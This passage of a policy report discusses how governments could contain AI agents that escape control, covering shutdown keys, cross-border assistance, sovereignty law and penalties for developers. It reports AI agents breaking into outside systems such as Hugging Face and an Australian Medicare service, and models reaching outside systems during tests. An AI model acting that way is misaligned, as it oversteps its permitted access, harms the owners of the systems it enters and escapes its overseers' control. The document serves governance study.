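Governments would be tempted to use an AI shutdown power when there is no emergency, whether to hold back a competitor's leading model or to weaken a rival's economy just before a military confrontation. They might not need to control the international body to do this. If duty officers have to act within hours, forged logs could be enough to get a rival's data centre disconnected. The more a country relies on AI for its hospitals and banks, the more harm such an order would do.

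Direct switches would also be a target for hackers, who might not need to steal the keys. If the switches work by withholding permission, hackers could shut the machines down by blocking the permission signal.

Defenders of emergency powers can answer that governments will use whatever powers they have in a real emergency, with or without a treaty. The American order relied on export-control law, apparently because the government had nothing better suited. A treaty with written triggers and limits could be less open to abuse than improvised measures. This is a good reason to write rules, but it does little to justify giving an international body the means to shut down systems itself.

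#### Several key-holders

One safeguard is to split control among several people or governments. Suppose there are five key-holders, an attacker has a 5% chance of capturing each key, and each key-holder has an 80% chance of being available and willing to act within the hour.

| Keys needed | Chance that an attacker captures enough | Chance that enough holders act in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | Over 99.9% |
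| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 94% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 33% |

Requiring three of the five keys gives most of the protection and slows a shutdown only slightly, while requiring all five would give each holder a veto. The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that the keys fail independently. A flaw in the software that all five holders use could expose every key at once. Governments do not always act independently either. If country C and two of its allies hold keys, the three can block any shutdown together.

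The internet's domain name system already relies on an arrangement of this kind. ICANN, which coordinates the system, can use the master key that protects it only when at least three of seven trusted outsiders attend in person. In February 2020, ICANN had to postpone one of these key ceremonies for four days because a safe would not open. The delay harmed nobody because the ceremonies are routine and have time to spare, but an emergency shutdown might not be able to wait.

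#### Automatic expiry

WHO's recommendations lapse after three months. A shutdown order could similarly lapse after three days unless a majority of treaty members voted to renew it. No single government could then prolong a mistaken order or end a justified one.

An expiry date does not stop governments from routinely renewing emergency powers. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, but presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than 45 years. Expiry can also be dangerous, because a shutdown order may lapse before engineers have found every copy of the AI system.

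A treaty could partly address this by setting different limits for different measures. Restrictions on wider networks would expire quickly, because they hurt the most people. Machines known to have run the system would stay disconnected until engineers had checked them, and an outside panel would periodically confirm that the checks were continuing.

#### Review and compensation

A court or independent panel could examine each order afterwards, with access to the evidence. Officials who expect a review may be more careful, and a published ruling would help prevent them from repeating the same mistake. But the review comes too late for the people affected. India's Supreme Court ruled in January 2020, five months into the Kashmir shutdown, that the government could not suspend internet access indefinitely. Full mobile speeds returned only in February 2021. The American order ended after 18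 days, before most courts would have reached a judgment.

Reviewers would also find it hard to judge a shutdown that worked. If the engineers disconnect four copies and nothing else happens, critics will call it an overreaction, and nobody can prove how far the copies would have spread. To judge fairly, reviewers should therefore ask whether the evidence available at the time met the agreed standard, not whether a disaster followed.

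Compensation is the biggest gap in existing powers, though it could make operators and officials more willing to act. Governments often pay farmers for healthy animals that vets kill to stop an outbreak, partly so that farmers report disease early. A shutdown fund could similarly pay data centre operators who disconnect promptly, even if the alarm proves false, and exclude any company whose negligence caused the incident. A levy on large developers could easily cover a $42 million false alarm, but it could not realistically cover a shutdown as costly as the CrowdStrike outage, at about $13 billion. Governments would therefore have to decide in advance how much of such a loss to leave with the businesses and households that suffer it.

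## Technical help and coordination across borders

An order to disconnect a machine cannot be carried out until someone has found the machine, and few governments employ people who can trace an AI agent through a busy network. Most would need experts from abroad. Nuclear safety has had a treaty for this kind of assistance since 1986, and computer security specialists have helped one another across borders for almost as long, much less formally.

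### How a country asks for nuclear help

After Chernobyl, governments paired the duty to give notice of an accident with a second treaty on dealing with one. Under the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, a country can ask for help even if the accident happened somewhere else. The convention has 131 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page on the convention. A request usually goes through these steps:

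1. The country contacts the IAEA, or another government directly, and describes the help it needs.
2. The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna assesses the request and gives initial advice. It may also send a fact-finding team, as IAEA's *International assistance* explains.
3. The centre passes the request to governments that may have suitable experts or equipment.
4. Each of those governments promptly decides whether it can help and on what terms. It is free to refuse.
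5. Foreign teams travel to the country or advise it from home. The country that asked for help directs the work, while each team normally keeps a leader of its own.

The centre has 29 permanent experts and more than 200 staff on standby, according to Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience*. They keep a contact point open at all hours, check incoming information and pass it on. States lend most of the specialists and equipment, which they list in advance in the Response and Assistance Network (RANET). The United Arab Emirates, for example, has registered to provide radiation surveys, laboratory analysis and medical support. Gulf Today (2024) reported that 43 countries had joined the register, about a third of the convention's parties. Registering does not commit a country to help, and the Emirates would still have to approve each request.

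The convention also settles legal questions in advance, so that lawyers don't have to argue about them during an emergency. Foreign helpers have immunity from arrest and lawsuits for what they do on duty, and the host country handles claims for any damage they cause. A state can opt out of these rules when it joins. Both sides must protect confidential information and use it only for the assistance. An AI treaty would need similar rules. Without them, an engineer who searched a foreign hospital's server for a hidden copy could be prosecuted for hacking, and the hospital would have no guarantee that its patient records would stay confidential.

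The IAEA organises at least ten emergency exercises a year, according to VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator. The largest take place every three to five years. IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025) describes one of these, which simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear power plant over 36 hours in June 2025. More than 75 countries took part, and seven sent teams to practise measuring radiation from the ground and the air. The scenario also included cyber threats, so some nuclear responders have already practised for an emergency that involves computer problems.

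### The system at Fukushima

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The Director General's report to the Board, IAEA (2011), records how the agency responded.

| Time after the earthquake | What the IAEA did |
|---|---|
| 56 minutes | Activated its emergency system |
| 1 hour 35 minutes | Reached Japan's nuclear regulator |
| 2 hours | Offered help |
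| 2 hours 20 minutes | Posted its first message to other governments |
| 1 day | Repeated the offer, and asked registered countries what they could send |
| 7 days | Began work with its first radiation monitoring team |
| 23 days | Sent reactor experts, the first international team to visit the damaged plant |
| 74 days | Began an 18-member fact-finding mission |

The alarm and messages worked well. Twenty-two countries and the European Commission offered help, and 37 countries besides Japan eventually sent radiation measurements. But Japan never invoked the Assistance Convention, and the IAEA could not send anyone uninvited. Japan instead accepted a good deal of help directly from the United States, which had its own experts and aircraft nearby.

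The agency also lacked the authority to interpret the information it received. Kaiser, in *Ceaseless vigilance*, quotes Elena Buglova, who led the centre's response, as wishing it had already had a mandate to assess the accident and predict its course. The centre could only receive, verify and exchange information, and governments gave it the wider mandate only after the accident. An AI emergency centre without such a mandate would have to forward a developer's assurance that everything was under control, even if its own analysts disagreed.

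A week's wait for the first team would be far too long if an AI agent were copying itself. Engineers can avoid much of that delay by examining logs from abroad. But if the affected country has cut its network links to contain the agent, it may also have cut off the people advising it, unless the two sides have set up a separate connection.

If an AI system escaped in the United States or China, the government there might well refuse foreign help, as Japan partly did at Fukushima. The most capable systems come mainly from these two countries, which have plenty of experts and strong reasons to keep foreigners away from their models. A system based on requests would do more for the countries that the copies reach next, which may host large data centres but have nobody who understands the model running in them.

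### The looser network in computer security

In November 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled a sizeable part of the early internet. The US government responded by funding the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. Most countries now have a national team, and these teams warn one another directly, often because their members have met at conferences or worked together on an earlier incident.

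Police have a more formal arrangement under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty with about 80 parties. Each party must name a contact available around the clock. Investigators in one country can ask the contact in another to have data preserved, to collect evidence or to locate a suspect. Quick preservation would be particularly useful in an AI incident because a hosting company may routinely erase the logs that show where an agent went next.

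Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* points out that the network serves only parties to the convention, and only for particular kinds of police cooperation. China and Russia are not parties. The convention also deals with crimes that people commit intentionally, so if an agent escaped by accident, a police contact could reasonably ask which person was under investigation, and there might be no answer.

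#### The Emotet takedown

Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely. It spread through email attachments, and its operators sold access to these computers to other criminals. German police began investigating it in August 2018. Police and the FBI later got into servers abroad and identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and January 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

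In the last week of January 2021, authorities took control of Emotet's infrastructure, which involved several hundred servers around the world. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists the participants as the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine. Europol and Eurojust, the European Union's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, coordinated the work.

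Infected computers regularly downloaded updates from Emotet's servers. Police replaced the malware on the servers in their own countries with a new file, which the infected computers downloaded at the next update. The file cut the computers off from the criminals but did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed. National response teams helped notify victims, and the FBI told authorities in more than 50 countries about compromised servers on their territory.

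Emotet stayed down for about ten months before criminals rebuilt it in November 2021, using another botnet to distribute it. A more recent operation faced a similar problem. Albanian Daily News' *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (2026) reported in June that six countries and private companies had acted against 326 servers and 142 domains. By November, Europol and nine countries were again dismantling StealC, one of the networks targeted in that operation, according to Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026).

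Police could target Emotet's central servers, but an escaped AI agent might not rely on any. Sality, a botnet that police disrupted on 31 August 2026, is a better comparison because its infected machines communicated directly with one another. At its peak, its operator had access to as many as a million machines. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) lists the participants as Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and the United States, along with the security company CrowdStrike and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit. They redirected traffic from infected computers away from the criminals. As the headline suggests, this took years to prepare, even though Sality itself was not trying to outwit the people dismantling it.

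#### Cooperation without a central command

Europol cannot seize a server or arrest anyone. The Emotet operation worked without a powerful central agency mainly because no country had to give another orders. Dutch and German police could each act on servers in their own country under their own law. The coordinators had to get everyone to act in the same week so that the criminals could not move their business to servers that were still running.

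The participants also wanted the same result. Emotet had cost its victims hundreds of millions of dollars, and no participating government had a reason to protect it. Finally, the people involved already had contacts in other countries and in the companies that ran the networks.

These conditions would partly hold for an escaped AI agent. Governments would usually want it stopped, though some might hope to capture the model, and each could disconnect machines on its own territory. But they would have days at most to organise the kind of operation that police took more than two years to prepare against Emotet. They would therefore need to agree on contacts, legal permissions and the division of labour before an agent escaped.

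### Computers in a country that will not act

The Emotet method fails if a country refuses to act against the servers on its territory. Suppose copies of an agent are running in country C, whose government will not disconnect them, and engineers in country A know how to break in and delete the copies. C has authority over its own territory, so A would generally need a legal justification to do so.

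Governments disagree about how strictly sovereignty limits cyber operations. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law did not specifically ban a cyber operation merely because it infringed another state's sovereignty. France took a much stricter view in 2019, saying that an unauthorised intrusion into French systems could be unlawful in itself. Even the Emotet takedown was legally uncertain, because computers in many countries downloaded the police file and their governments had probably not all agreed. The police kept the file's effect narrow and left the owners' data alone. Deleting a large model from a data centre, perhaps along with other customers' work, would be much harder to present as harmless.

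#### Consent

C's consent is the simplest justification. C could agree to a particular operation when A calls, or it could sign a treaty that permits certain measures in advance. A may also be able to avoid the problem by asking the company that runs the data centre to disconnect the customer. A cloud company can often do this under its contract, without any foreign official touching a machine in C. This approach will not work if C's government owns the data centre or orders the company to leave the agent running.

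#### Necessity

If A acted without consent, it could plead necessity. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state cannot use the plea if it contributed to the danger, and it may still owe compensation even if the plea succeeds.

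The Commission gave the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground outside British waters in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that environmental dangers had justified abandoning a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia. The court found that Hungary had not shown the dangers to be certain or imminent enough, and that it had other ways to deal with them.

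A government facing an escaped AI agent could easily fail in the same way. Early on, the copies might have done little damage, so the danger would be hard to prove. By the time it was obvious, breaking into C might no longer be enough. C could also say that A could have cut its own network links to C instead. And if the agent came from a company in A, C would argue that A had contributed to the emergency by regulating the company badly. A government is not automatically responsible for a company's carelessness, but the argument would not be frivolous.

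#### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's breach of international law, to make that state comply. It must be proportionate, cannot involve force, and should be reversible where possible. The responding state must normally call on the other to comply first, but it can skip some of the formalities if it urgently needs to protect its rights.

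C must have done something wrong before A can act against it. The arrival of an agent from elsewhere on C's computers does not by itself mean that C broke the law. If C's officials did not know about the agent, or knew but lacked the skill to stop it, A would have no wrongful act to respond to and should offer C help instead.

The case against a country is stronger if it knows about the agent and could stop it but refuses. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Three years later, in the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice ruled that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and held it responsible for giving no warning. Some governments and lawyers think the same duty applies to computers, while others treat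 it as only a voluntary standard.

In the same judgment, the court held that Britain violated Albanian sovereignty when it swept the channel for mines after the explosions without Albania's permission, partly to secure evidence. The court reached this conclusion even though Albania had failed in its own duty, so the ruling should worry anyone planning to intervene.

A new treaty could remove some of this uncertainty by requiring each member to disconnect identified machines after a valid warning. A refusal would then clearly be a breach, and other members could respond with countermeasures. The treaty would not bind a country that stayed out. Other governments would face much less legal risk in restricting their own network connections to such a country, since telecommunications law generally allows states to suspend international services if they notify other states.

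### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

France called the Security Council's meeting of 23 September 2026 after a summer of incidents with AI agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that by then Anthropic had described four cases in which its models reached outside systems during tests.

The speakers from science and industry largely agreed that incidents should not stay inside companies. Their proposals, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises them, dealt with different parts of the problem:

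- Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. He also wanted agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Sam Altman wanted fast and accurate reporting, along with secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities and threats.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He added common tests for loss of control and misuse, ways to verify commitments, and a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.
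- Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested that companies should have to share full traces of what their agents did.

Altman's proposed channels would be the most useful in an emergency, because they would carry information that someone could act on the same day. Bengio's common definition of an incident has to come first. If China counts an event as an incident when an agent leaves its test environment, but the United States does so only when the agent causes damage, each will think the other is hiding information. The full traces Delangue proposes would help investigators most but would be the hardest to obtain, since they may contain customers' data and instructions for exploiting unfixed flaws.

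The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, were less enthusiastic. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He offered to share the technology's benefits with allies and partners. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, said every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He warned against cliques that force others to take sides, criticised unnamed powers for seeking "digital hegemony", and called on countries to promote open-source models.

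Neither statement rules out countries helping one another in an emergency. Because Kratsios objected to a governing structure, a central agency with powers over American companies is probably out of reach for now. A club of American allies would not satisfy China, since Fu objected to exclusive groups. An arrangement between national experts that includes both countries and has no authority over either would avoid both complaints. Countries could also discuss such an arrangement at the G20, where British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband promised to put AI control at the centre of the agenda when Britain leads the group in 2027.

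### Proposals for an AI response

More countries have arrangements for international discussion than for practical coordination. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information. More than half had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and sharing standards, while fewer than 30% had them for notifying other countries of risks and holding joint exercises. About 40% had stable arrangements for emergency response and recovery. The assessment would miss secret preparations, but arrangements unknown to foreign responders would be of little use to them.

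#### A network of safety institutes

Just Security proposes a standing rapid response network of the government institutes that test advanced AI. It would include those in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada, as well as a Chinese counterpart. Members would commit to exchanging data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crossed a border. Separate agreements would oblige governments to respond as far as their domestic powers allowed, and would set a minimum response that every signatory could manage. According to the proposal, such agreements could be working within months and would need no new treaty body.

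The proposal drew on a case of misuse. In December 2025, users got Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, to produce thousands of sexualised images of real people every hour, including some of children. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Britain and France investigated, and other governments made their own demands. The company then restricted the images country by country. Faster coordination might have got a better response from xAI, but xAI was always able to change its own product, so the case is weak evidence about how coordination would help with a system that nobody controls.

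A deadline of 24 to 48 hours is rather slow when an escaped agent is copying itself. The network could keep 48 hours for a full report and require a warning within an hour. It would also have to give the institutes duty officers, because most of their staff are researchers who test models and have no power to disconnect anything. The institutes' advantage is that they understand the models, and some institutes already have access agreements with developers.

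#### Protocols prepared in advance

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights. Binding global rules may therefore become possible only after a crisis. Until then, they argue, governments should draft agreements they can adopt quickly, with fixed main obligations and separate parts they can adapt to the emergency.

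The paper's example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, under which countries agreed to reduce powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft had been ready for years before governments were willing to accept it. This shows that having a draft ready can speed up diplomacy once politics changes, but in this case governments could wait years for an agreement. A treaty that ministers still have to sign would come too late for an AI emergency already under way, though it would help with the next one.

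Other parts of the Chatham House plan could work sooner. An international organisation can prepare its own procedures without waiting for every state to agree on a treaty. Governments and companies could also agree on red lines whose crossing would trigger information sharing and, if necessary, prepared shutdowns. These arrangements have to be in force before a crisis, even if nobody uses them for years.

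Wilkinson and colleagues recommend starting rapid-response teams among allies that already share intelligence, such as the members of the G7 or the Five Eyes. This makes sense for confidential material, because these allies can begin exchanging it without first building trust. But copies of an agent will not stay in allied countries, and the players in the RAND exercises considered China an essential partner against a runaway system. An allied team could examine the confidential evidence itself and share the addresses of infected machines with everyone who needs them, including China.

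#### Direct contact between the United States and China

In late 2026, direct US–China cooperation rests largely on the September agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. The channel is more limited than a joint response team, and using it doesn't require either country to reveal how its models work. If American engineers found a dangerous agent on servers in Shanghai, they could send the servers' addresses to Chinese officials and ask them to disconnect the machines.

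Each proposal would need its own rules on information. One way to divide them is as follows.

| Proposal | Data to share | Access to the model | Secrecy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of safety institutes | Affected machines, agent logs and relevant account records | Supervised tests on a contained copy that stays with the developer | Use for the response only, with legal permission to share personal data |
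| Prepared protocols | A standard first report, then the company records that each trigger releases | Companies agree in advance who may examine a model, and where | Agreed levels of confidentiality, and rules on who speaks to the public |
| US–China channel | Machine addresses, times, a digital fingerprint of the model's files, and whether anyone can stop it | None for the first message; developer-run tests if both sides agree | No intelligence sources, and no treating a warning as an admission of guilt |

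In all three proposals, the hardest information to share is how the agent gets into new machines. Other countries need it to protect themselves, but a description of an unfixed flaw could also be used to attack them. The Assistance Convention's rule that helpers may use confidential information only for the assistance would be hard to enforce between rivals. In many cases, the sender could instead name the product to disconnect and withhold how the attack works until the manufacturer has a fix. This would slow some defenders down, and American officials would still have to decide whether to warn China about a flaw that American spies were using.

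A contact line also depends on both sides being willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. Calls on an AI channel would be more likely to get an answer if it connected technical duty officers who could act on a warning without a minister's approval, even when relations were poor. Regular use would also help. American and Soviet operators tested their 1963 hotline every hour, and the two AI teams could similarly send each other the address of a harmless test machine and time how long the other side takes to disconnect it.

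## Penalties for developers and governments that lose control

American and Chinese engineers can try to disconnect an escaped agent, but any fine has to fall on the company that built it. Ordinary threats can still work on companies, which have money to lose and managers who can go to prison, and on governments, which have trade and alliances to protect. Penalties can give a developer a reason to take precautions, discourage hiding an incident, and put pressure on a government that refuses to help contain one.

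The incidents of 2026 showed that existing law can do little to penalize developers and governments that lose control. As of early December, no government appears to have announced a fine or a criminal charge over any of the incidents.

### Hacking laws and intent

Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American hacking law, must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were inside Hugging Face until the break-in was over.

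Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But a prosecution would be difficult because no employee knowingly broke into Hugging Face. If one had, a court could treat that employee's knowledge as the company's. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands.

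Elimu Kajunju, an attorney, argued that only the first company could plead ignorance. After several incidents, developers know that their agents can break into computers, so another break-in is arguably a knowing one. That seems right as a matter of blame, but the Act's main offences require knowing or intentional access. Knowing that agents sometimes break into computers, without knowing that one is doing so now, is closer to recklessness.

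Australian prosecutors would have the same problem. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore notes that they must prove that a person intended the unauthorised access, and that much of the evidence would be abroad.

No court has yet decided how to find intent when a program breaks in without anyone asking it to. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that an American appeals court ruled in August that Amazon was unlikely to win a hacking claim over Perplexity's AI agents, which had entered Amazon customers' accounts. But those agents were working for human users.

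American officials do not seem eager to prosecute developers who lose control of their AI systems. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (ABC News, 2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel suggested the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. That would exclude every developer involved in the 2026 incidents. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to the operators of AI agents.

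### A lawsuit and a consumer investigation

Civil law is more promising, because a claimant can often win without proving a crime. Since January 2026, a Californian law has barred companies from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the first prominent attempt to use it. On 29 September a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the state's computer crime law. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

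The suit has two weaknesses. Even with the autonomy defence banned, the plaintiff must still prove its allegation that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused someone to. The ban also concerns harm to the plaintiff, but the agents broke into Hugging Face, which did not bring the case.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. On 14 October the FTC sent the two companies formal demands, each more than 50 pages long, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's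 *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC has not found that either company broke the law.

Consumer law is poorly suited to penalizing developers that lose control of their AI systems. The FTC's easiest case would probably be that a company advertised better safeguards than it had, so a company that publishes little about safety runs less risk than one that publishes a lot. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that incident logs and safety documents start to look like evidence once the FTC is investigating. The FTC can usually seek fines only when a company breaks a specific rule or an earlier order, so the first result might be an order to improve safeguards, with fines if the company ignores it.

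### Australia's response

Australia has gone furthest in planning new penalties. After the Medicare breach, its government commissioned a rapid review. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, in its *Terms of Reference*, asked the review to consider whether current offences and penalties were enough to deter such incidents. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but it did not publish the report.

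The Australian government has accepted 18 recommendations from an AI review, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one recommendation is to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. Another asks officials to consider changes to the criminal law. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further in public, promising mandatory protections in a bill that the government plans to introduce in 2027.

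He also announced an AI safety regulator. It could impose "significant penalties" on companies that neglect mandatory security measures, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has not said how large the penalties would be.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it means for a developer |
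|---|---|---|
| American and Australian hacking offences | Law | Hard to apply if no person intended the access |
| California's ban on the autonomy defence | Law since January 2026 | It cannot escape a civil claim by blaming the AI |
| FTC Act | Law; investigation under way | A possible order, with fines for breaking it |
| Duties to report incidents in the EU and California | Law | Fines for failing to report |
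| Extension of American hacking law to operators of AI agents | Bill in Congress | Possible criminal liability |
| Australian AI regulator and mandatory reporting | Announced; bill planned for 2027 | Penalties of unknown size |
| Australian "failure to prevent" offence | Under consideration | Possible conviction without proof of intent |

OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach, according to *Guardian* reporting that Bot Mutiny summarises. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the breach would have broken the proposed laws. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The companies acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify a victim's government.

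#### Failure to prevent

A company would commit the proposed offence if it was responsible for developing a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and if it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would examine what the company did beforehand and would no longer need to find a person who intended the break-in.

Britain introduced a similar offence for bribery in 2010, and Australia introduced one for foreign bribery in 2024. If someone working for a company pays a bribe to win business for it, the company is guilty unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. This gives companies a direct incentive to take precautions.

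A company can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery only if somebody has committed bribery, which is already a crime. An AI agent cannot commit a crime in this sense, so lawmakers creating a similar offence for AI would have to define "harmful conduct" by what the agent does, such as entering a computer without permission. They would also have to decide who must prove whether the company took reasonable steps to prevent that conduct. If the company has to prove it, as in the bribery laws, it has a strong reason to keep good records.

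If such an offence had covered the Hugging Face breach, a prosecutor could have pointed out that OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its servers. OpenAI could have replied that it took the server offline and reported the flaw promptly. A court could have resolved that dispute, but not one about what OpenAI intended.

The offence suits developers that run their own models. It is harder to apply fairly when a company releases a model for anyone to download and someone else removes its safeguards. Patel similarly warned against punishing people who lawfully created something that a criminal later altered. One answer would be to judge the developer only on the steps it could have taken before release, such as testing how easily people could remove the safeguards.

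### Reporting or hiding

Punishing developers for incidents gives them a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to hide them. A developer that cares only about money gains by reporting if

*R* < *p* × *F*

where *R* is the penalty after reporting, *p* is the chance that somebody discovers a hidden incident, and *F* is the penalty for hiding it. With a 20% chance of discovery and a $10 million penalty after reporting, the penalty for hiding must be more than $50 million.

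| Chance of discovery | Penalty after reporting | Penalty for hiding must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 million | $200 million |
| 20% | $10 million | $50 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $20 million |
| 20% | $1 million | $5 million |

The chance that a break-in is discovered may be low. Services Australia had not noticed the Medicare breach in the 12 weeks before OpenAI's email. Brinsa writes that organisations whose systems Anthropic's models had entered during tests had not noticed either. Hugging Face did catch its intruders, but nobody can count the break-ins that neither side has found or disclosed.

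California's fines look far too small by this measure. The maximum under its law on advanced AI is $1 million per violation. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected fine is at most $200,000, so reporting is worthwhile only if it costs less. A company could easily spend $200,000 on lawyers. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, which at the same 20% chance makes reporting worthwhile if it costs less than $120 million. That assumes the incident falls under the EU's rules and that the Commission would impose the maximum.

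Companies have other reasons to be honest. OpenAI told Australia about the breach although no AI law required it to. But both the breach and the delay hurt its reputation, and another company might conclude that OpenAI should have kept quiet.

Personal liability can make it riskier for managers to hide incidents. In 2016 hackers stole the data of 57 million people from the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber paid them $100,000 and kept the breach secret, and later paid American states $148 million to settle. The FTC was then investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and in 2022 a jury convicted the company's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing that investigation. The FTC's current demands may therefore affect AI companies well before any ruling, since a manager who conceals a relevant incident now risks prosecution.

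The calculation also assumes that the developer knows about the incident. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of old runs. If every incident found this way costs $10 million, the cheapest policy is not to search. A regulator would need to punish companies that fail to keep logs or check them, and be more lenient with those that search honestly.

### Protecting those who report

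Aviation regulators have dealt with this conflict for half a century. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar instructions and nearly hit the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines' pilots.

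The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in the United States in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it has learned. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, even if the aviation regulator, the FAA, finds out by other means. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and a pilot cannot use it if the FAA has found another violation by that pilot in the previous five years.

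The FAA's separate programme for airlines is a closer model for AI developers. Under it, the FAA generally waives the fine if an airline discloses an accidental violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation immediately and fixes the cause.

Critics object that such protection excuses negligence, and a 2007 case supports them. Southwest Airlines disclosed that 46 of its aircraft had missed mandatory inspections for cracks, then kept flying some of them for days. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure anyway. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million. The rules prohibited protecting an airline that continued the violation after disclosing it, but the official responsible for enforcing them was too close to Southwest.

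Based on the case, an AI agency could protect developers only if they stop the dangerous activity, so that one that reports an escape but continues the same tests would lose protection. It could also have some officials receive reports and others decide penalties. Australia's review similarly recommends exploring protections for developers who disclose incidents, modelled on the country's "Limited Use" rules for cyberattacks. Under those rules, officials generally cannot bring a civil case against a company using information it volunteered, though they can still use evidence from elsewhere.

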